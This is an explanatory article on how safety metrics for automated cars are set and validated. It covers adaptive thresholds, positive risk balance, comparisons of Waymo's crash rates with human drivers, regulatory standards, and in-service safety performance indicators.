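| PRISMA | How surrounding traffic is likely to move | Known outcomes and expected trends |
| Ordinal learning | Which of two moments is more dangerous | Real crashes and near-crashes |

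### Moving the threshold during operation

Drivers and conditions change after a metric is trained, so some systems keep adjusting it. Kalantari and colleagues tried this with recordings of 39 Belgian drivers on 7,163 trips. Their system labels a stretch of driving as risky if, for example, the driver follows too closely or brakes too hard, then trains models to predict these labels. It adjusts the threshold over time, and again when a model's combined score for accuracy and F1 (the balanced version of the F-beta score) drops below its previous best.

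Using prediction scores to adjust the threshold for risky driving makes the system more responsive. However, a threshold that makes risky driving easier to predict may not be any closer to the point where driving becomes harmful.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, uses the system's own errors instead. Conformal risk control sets a threshold once and needs new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The adaptive method drops this requirement by correcting the setting after every case:

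$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

For a monitor that should miss at most a share *α* of hazards, err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the monitor missed hazard *t* and 0 if it caught it. The working value *α<sub>t</sub>* controls the threshold, and a lower *α<sub>t</sub>* makes the monitor more cautious. The step size is *γ*. With *α* = 0.02 and *γ* = 0.01, a miss lowers *α<sub>t</sub>* by 0.0098 and a catch raises it by 0.0002, so it takes 49 catches to offset one miss.

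After *T* hazards, the share of misses satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds for any sequence of hazards, however the conditions change, because *α<sub>t</sub>* cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, the monitor reacts to everything and stops missing hazards, which raises *α<sub>t</sub>* again. If it rises above one, the monitor reacts to nothing, and every miss lowers it. In the example, the miss rate after 100,000 hazards must be within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

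But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. Suppose the monitor's working value starts at the target of 0.02, and the monitor catches 2,500 hazards in a row in clear weather because they are much easier than the calibration cases. The working value rises to 0.52, which makes the monitor very lax. If the car then drives into fog, the monitor could, in the worst case, miss the next 51 hazards before the value returns to 0.02. All the misses would be in fog, but the overall miss rate would still meet the target, at 51 of 2,551 hazards, or 2.0 percent.

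A larger step would make the monitor recover faster, but also relax faster in easy conditions. Keeping a separate working value for fog prevents clear weather from relaxing the fog value, but the guarantee is then useful only after many hazards in fog. After 51 such hazards, the formula still allows the miss rate to differ from the target by more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

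The rule also needs a record of every miss. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but passes without hitting them, the miss may go unrecorded. If the software counts such cases as successes, they make the monitor less strict when they should make it stricter.

### When dangerous driving is normal

A metric that learns from common behaviour can fail to flag dangerous behaviour when it is common. Suppose that at 30 metres per second, 1 percent of drivers on one motorway follow at less than 15 metres, while 10 percent do so on another. A metric that flags the closest 2 percent of gaps on each road would flag a 15-metre gap on the first but not on the second. On both roads, a car covers that gap in half a second, so the cars would collide if the one ahead braked hard and the one behind braked equally hard a second later.

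The Bhopal threshold has the same weakness. If every driver there halved their margins, the clustering method would halve the threshold to about 0.6 seconds and label the same share of encounters as high-risk. FutureRisk partly shares this weakness. It counts an evasive manoeuvre as critical if it is harder than 95 percent of the values for that type of encounter in the same dataset, so about 5 percent of values exceed the limit whether traffic is calm or violent.

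Li and colleagues argue against measures of this kind because rare states can be safe and common ones dangerous. Their own score partly avoids this problem by relying on recorded crashes and near-crashes. PRISMA also learns from local traffic, but its simulations define a crash the same way whatever the local traffic is like, so a city where people often brake hard gets a higher risk rather than a more tolerant standard.

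The evidence does not show that measures of normal behaviour usually fail. The 2024 version of the generalised measure, trained on German lane changes, detected American near-crashes, presumably because near-crashes are unusual nearly everywhere. Such measures are probably least reliable for habits such as tailgating, which many drivers practise for years without an accident.

Retraining a metric can make it worse over time. For example, a company might update its metric every year with recordings from its own automated cars, and flag the closest 1 percent of following gaps. If each year's software follows 5 percent more closely than the last, a typical gap at 30 metres per second shrinks from 60 metres to 36 in ten years, but the metric still flags only 1 percent of gaps.

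Physical bounds limit how far learning can change a metric. FutureRisk's bound is symmetrical, so learning can either halve or double the required time. A one-sided bound would be safer. The network could increase the required time whenever the context seemed difficult, but could never reduce it below what the car needs to react and brake. Someone would still have to choose the reaction time and braking rate, as with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

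Developers can also calculate a fixed metric on the same recordings. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) defines one candidate, evasive acceleration, as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, but moving 1.8 metres sideways within two seconds would take only 0.9 m/s², so its evasive acceleration is at most 0.9 m/s². The definition has no adjustable settings, so nobody can tune it to local habits. However, it does not account for whether the next lane is free, and developers must still decide how much acceleration is too much.

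In the example of the shrinking gaps, even the average gap in seconds would serve as a reference, since it falls from 2.0 to 1.2 while the adaptive metric stays constant. The developer can use a disagreement like this to decide where to look for evidence of actual harm. It doesn't prove that the adaptive metric is wrong, because drivers may have better brakes or the fixed metric may not suit the road.

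Evidence for an adaptive metric has to come from crashes and near-crashes that were not used to train the metric or set its threshold. Developers also have to break it down by condition, because an adaptive metric can do well on average and badly in rain. Splitting the data this way leaves too few cases in each condition. If a metric recognises nine of ten recorded near-crashes in rain, its true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. A developer who cannot collect more data should use whichever threshold is stricter in rain, fixed or adaptive, and accept the extra false alarms.

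## Acceptance levels and checks after deployment

Some risk remains whatever threshold a developer sets for rain or fog, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Safety engineers call this limit a risk acceptance criterion. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which defines a common vocabulary for risk in automated driving, derives the need for such criteria from the international standards IEC 61508 and ISO 21448. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that a vehicle can cause even when none of its parts has failed.

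*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that American car makers certify their own vehicles, and that the regulator usually acts only by recall, after a dangerous feature is on the road. In Europe, a manufacturer needs a government certificate before it can sell a vehicle. The legal test in the United States and the European Union is the absence of unreasonable risk, while in Britain the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Neither test sets a numerical limit, so the debate usually starts from a comparison with human drivers.

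### Safer than a human driver

Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated car do no more harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen trace it to a German government ethics commission, which argued in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The German car industry has since adopted it as its main guide to acceptable safety.

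People disagree about how much safer than human drivers automated cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. A report by RAND, an American research institute, popularised a much lower bar of 10 percent safer. Koopman's later essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* puts American road deaths at about 40,000 a year. If every car were automated, the 10 percent bar would allow 36,000 deaths a year, a factor of four to five 8,000 to 10,000, and a factor of a hundred 400.

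### Finding a comparable human driver

A fair comparison is between an automated car and human drivers on similar roads. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the state's toll motorway. Suppose the human death rate is 1 unit on the motorway and 3 across all roads. If an automated car uses only the motorway and has a rate of 1.5, its rate is half the human average for all roads but 50 percent higher than that of human drivers on the motorway.

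Someone must also decide whether the baseline includes drunk drivers. Leaving them out makes the standard stricter. Koopman and Widen treat the decision as a policy choice that data cannot settle.

The vehicles matter too, because automated cars are usually new and well equipped. Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, a new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it, and the same car has 90 when the computer drives it. The company can truthfully claim 10 percent fewer crashes than average, although switching on the computer makes the car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

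Newer equipment seems to explain little of why Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has fewer insurance claims than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. They had 86 and 90 percent fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance. These figures imply that the recent cars themselves had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than average, so the choice of baseline still matters.

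Reporting rules can distort the comparison even more. Until June 2025, American companies had to report any physical contact involving a highly automated car, however slight. Human drivers often report nothing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites an estimate that the police never hear about more than half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries.

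To compare driverless cars with human drivers on the same basis, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For Waymo, the reportable share was 18 to 19 percent. Counting every incident would therefore raise its rate to about 7 per million miles, roughly 75 percent higher than the human rate instead of 68 percent lower.

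The judgement is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each incident, or all three had to settle it in discussion. They excluded motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time, but lacked the data to match time of day or vehicle type.

### What the crash record shows

Several comparisons of driverless and human crash rates now exist, with different baselines. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and separates crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes the study as peer-reviewed and lists its main results. Waymo has also published newer figures that run to June 2026.

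| Comparison | Driverless miles | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

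All of these results favour Waymo, and the independent study by Teoh and colleagues supports the company's own. Their estimate is based on about 64 Waymo crashes. A standard calculation for counts of this size gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent for the reduction. The interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in judging which crashes a person would have reported.

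The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer events. Waymo estimated earlier that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, driving 4 million miles a week with 92 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers. That implies human drivers would have had about 65 in 271.3 million miles, so a 95 percent reduction leaves about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent.

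Waymo's record is still too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the American average of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and a company that halved the rate would cause about two. Nobody can reliably distinguish the two rates with so few deaths, and the miles also come from many versions of the software.

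An overall figure also can't show differences between places. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that the reduction in the institute's study was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but 35 percent in San Francisco. Inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain some of the gap, or the cars may really have a smaller advantage in San Francisco.

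Waymo is also the only company in the institute's comparison, because it publishes its mileage voluntarily and American law does not require others to do so. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it covers every company that files reports. The mix can show, for example, that a larger share of a company's crashes happen at junctions. But it would look the same if every type of crash became twice as common, so it cannot show whether the cars are safe.

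IIHS calls for better federal monitoring in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues say that reading every incident description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

### When total harm falls but pedestrians lose

Even a perfect crash comparison can fail to show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and automated cars would kill 70 over the same distance.

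| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The automated cars satisfy positive risk balance with 30 percent fewer deaths overall, but they kill 50 percent more pedestrians. Most of the benefit goes to people in vehicles, while people on foot bear a risk they did not choose. The cars save 40 people inside vehicles and kill 10 more outside, so giving pedestrian deaths extra weight would change the result only if each counted for more than four deaths in vehicles. Koopman objects to any such weighting because it lets gains for one group offset losses for another.

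Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as necessary but argue that it is not enough, because risk can be unequal and because cars running the same software can fail together, for example when a power cut disables traffic lights. They also point out that courts judge individual acts. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is guilty even after forty years of safe driving, and they see no reason to excuse a computer because its average safety record is good.

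Koopman and Widen are equally critical of metrics that count only crashes for which the automated car is to blame. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car without ever being legally at fault. They therefore want automated cars to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

Their two papers propose a set of constraints that an automated car must meet separately:

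- It does no more harm overall than human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions.
- It does not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, such as children or road workers.
- It avoids driving that would be negligent in a person, and it drives defensively enough to avoid other people's mistakes.
- It has no specific dangerous behaviour that would justify a recall.
- Its maker follows the industry's safety standards, and does not shift the blame for design faults onto test drivers or customers.

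In a later essay, Koopman adds that automated cars should not make transport as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains. Once a car meets every threshold, he sees no reason to delay its deployment for further improvement.

Waymo's record does not show the harms in two of these examples. Kusano and colleagues found 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often. But collision statistics leave out other dangers. Streetsblog mentions driverless cars that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles, and crash databases would not record the death of a patient whose ambulance was blocked and arrived too late.

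The main objection to adding constraints is that they delay a technology that would save lives. RAND's report, as Koopman and Widen describe it, argues for deployment as soon as automated cars reduce total harm. In the invented region, each year of delay results in 30 more deaths. If engineers need two years to bring pedestrian deaths back down to 20, 60 more people would die during the wait. The improved cars would then kill 60 people a year instead of 70.

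Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the company would do without it. If it would make the same improvement within two years of launching, the delay saves nobody and leads to 60 more deaths. If it would never make the improvement once the cars were on sale, the delay starts to save lives overall after eight years. A regulator might avoid the choice by allowing a launch on roads with few pedestrians while the company works on the fault.

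Some constraints also cause more delay than others. A company can test before launch whether its car stops for red lights and school buses. Showing that no group faces a higher risk takes much longer. Pedestrians account for a fifth of the deaths in the example, so it takes five times as many miles to observe a given number of pedestrian deaths as to observe the same number of deaths overall. Each extra group also gives an acceptable car another chance to fail by bad luck, so the constraint is workable only if the regulator names a few groups in advance. A city may reasonably worry about the effect on buses and trains, but that effect depends on fares and transport policy, which a validation metric for the car cannot measure.

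### How a developer decides on a release

A new version of the software has no crash record, so the developer needs other evidence before releasing it. Waymo refers to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company says its cars also undergo a safety review that goes beyond performance data.

Waymo has proposed a benchmark based on a model driver called NIEON, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Like the model drivers in UN Regulation 157, NIEON can be used to decide whether the car should have avoided a simulated crash. This benchmark is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, many of whom are tired or looking at a phone.

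Koopman considers the model-driver benchmark too simple because it starts only when the conflict is visible. Suppose a car passes a crowded playground at the speed limit and brakes very quickly when a child runs out. It may match the model driver's response and still hit the child, whereas a careful person would have slowed down before any child moved. A developer who used this benchmark alone would miss the car's failure to anticipate danger.

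Developers can also predict deaths from the rate of milder crashes, which are common enough to measure early. Koopman and Widen doubt these predictions are accurate, because a software fault could cause a cluster of severe crashes without many minor ones beforehand.

### What rules and standards require

Most rules and standards require developers to justify their choice of metrics but do not prescribe one. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* compares UN Regulation 157 with the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles, both of which use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. The EU regulation ties the acceptance criteria to the system's operating domain and gives accident statistics as an example. The UN regulation does not tie its criteria to the domain, which leaves more room for argument about which human drivers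 to use as the baseline. Neither regulation explains how to handle concerns that accident totals leave out, such as a shift of risk onto pedestrians.

ISO 21448 calls for developers to define their acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers the safety of the learned components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The developer therefore has to explain how a metric relates to safety, which makes a poorly chosen one easier to challenge.

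Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers to state in the instructions that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not specify the metrics or the level. It affects cars only indirectly, through vehicle approval rules.

Standards often have less force than they seem to. Koopman and Widen note that the United States has not required car makers to follow the industry's own safety standards. A developer can also claim to meet a standard after checking only the hardware, though most of the danger may come from the software.

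Recalls work well for a specific fault, such as a car that rolls through stop signs, but regulators rarely recall a model just because it crashes more than others for no identifiable reason. Koopman imagines a city full of automated cars that drive like an average 18-year-old. They might make the roads much more dangerous without any single defect that a recall could fix.

### Assumptions that only use can test

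The National Academies report concludes that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. For example, engineers can test whether a car recognises unfamiliar objects by leaving some known objects out of its training. The result is useful only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones that the car will encounter after deployment.

The report also finds that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives too little weight to rare events. It recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios, setting accuracy targets for each based on the possible harm, and having a separate team collect the test data. The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. They also call for metrics tied to particular tasks and scenarios, because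 general performance scores are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

Even so, no catalogue of scenarios will include every surprise, so developers have to keep checking their assumptions after the system enters service.

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether the assumptions in a safety case are true. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), a blog post about the standard, gives the example of a car with two computers, either of which can take over if the other fails. The safety case assumes that each fails once a year. If one fails every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing because the other keeps working, but eventually both will fail at the same time. Counting computer failures would reveal the problem on the first day, without waiting for a crash.

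### From an assumption to a new threshold

The same post suggests counting disagreements between sensors to detect missed hazards. Suppose a car has three sensors that each look for pedestrians, and the software accepts the majority's answer. Each sensor had a recall of 99.9 percent in validation, so the safety case assumes that each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so the majority should miss about three pedestrians in a million.

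If each of the three sensors independently misses a pedestrian with probability *p*, they disagree about that pedestrian with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). At the assumed *p* of 0.001, that is about three disagreements per 1,000 pedestrians. The company sets a limit of five per 1,000 and measures the rate in service, excluding disagreements where the recording shows no pedestrian.

| Conditions | Share of pedestrians met | Disagreements per 1,000 | Missed by the majority, per million |
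|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 98% | 2.4 | 2 |
| Dusk | 2% | 30 | 300 |
| All | 100% | 3.0 | 8 |

The overall rate of disagreement is exactly what the company expected, but at dusk it is six times the limit. Each sensor misses 1 percent of pedestrians at dusk, ten times the assumed share. The majority vote misses a pedestrian only when at least two sensors do, so its miss rate at dusk is about 100 times what the safety case assumed. Only 2 percent of pedestrians are encountered at dusk, but they make up about three quarters of those the car misses.

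The validation result was correct, since the sensors still have an average recall of 99.9 percent, but average recall was the wrong metric because good performance in daylight hid poor performance at dusk. The company should instead require 99.9 percent recall in each lighting condition, and keep the cars off the road at dusk until they meet that requirement. It could also lower the sensors' confidence thresholds at dusk, but it would then need another metric to track needless braking.

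The indicator gives an early warning. After the fleet has met 1,000 pedestrians at dusk, the company will have seen about 30 disagreements instead of three. On average, the cars would meet more than 3,000 pedestrians at dusk before missing one, and the miss might go unrecorded unless the car hit someone.

Counting disagreements cannot reveal a pedestrian whom all three sensors miss. If heavy fog blinded them all, the disagreement rate might even fall while the danger rose. The company also needs to track other indicators, such as near misses and objects whose classification keeps changing. Before Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg, its software repeatedly changed how it classified her. If earlier drives had included similar changes, counting them could have warned the engineers that the software was losing track of people. Someone would also have needed to set a limit and have the authority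 to stop the tests when the car exceeded it.
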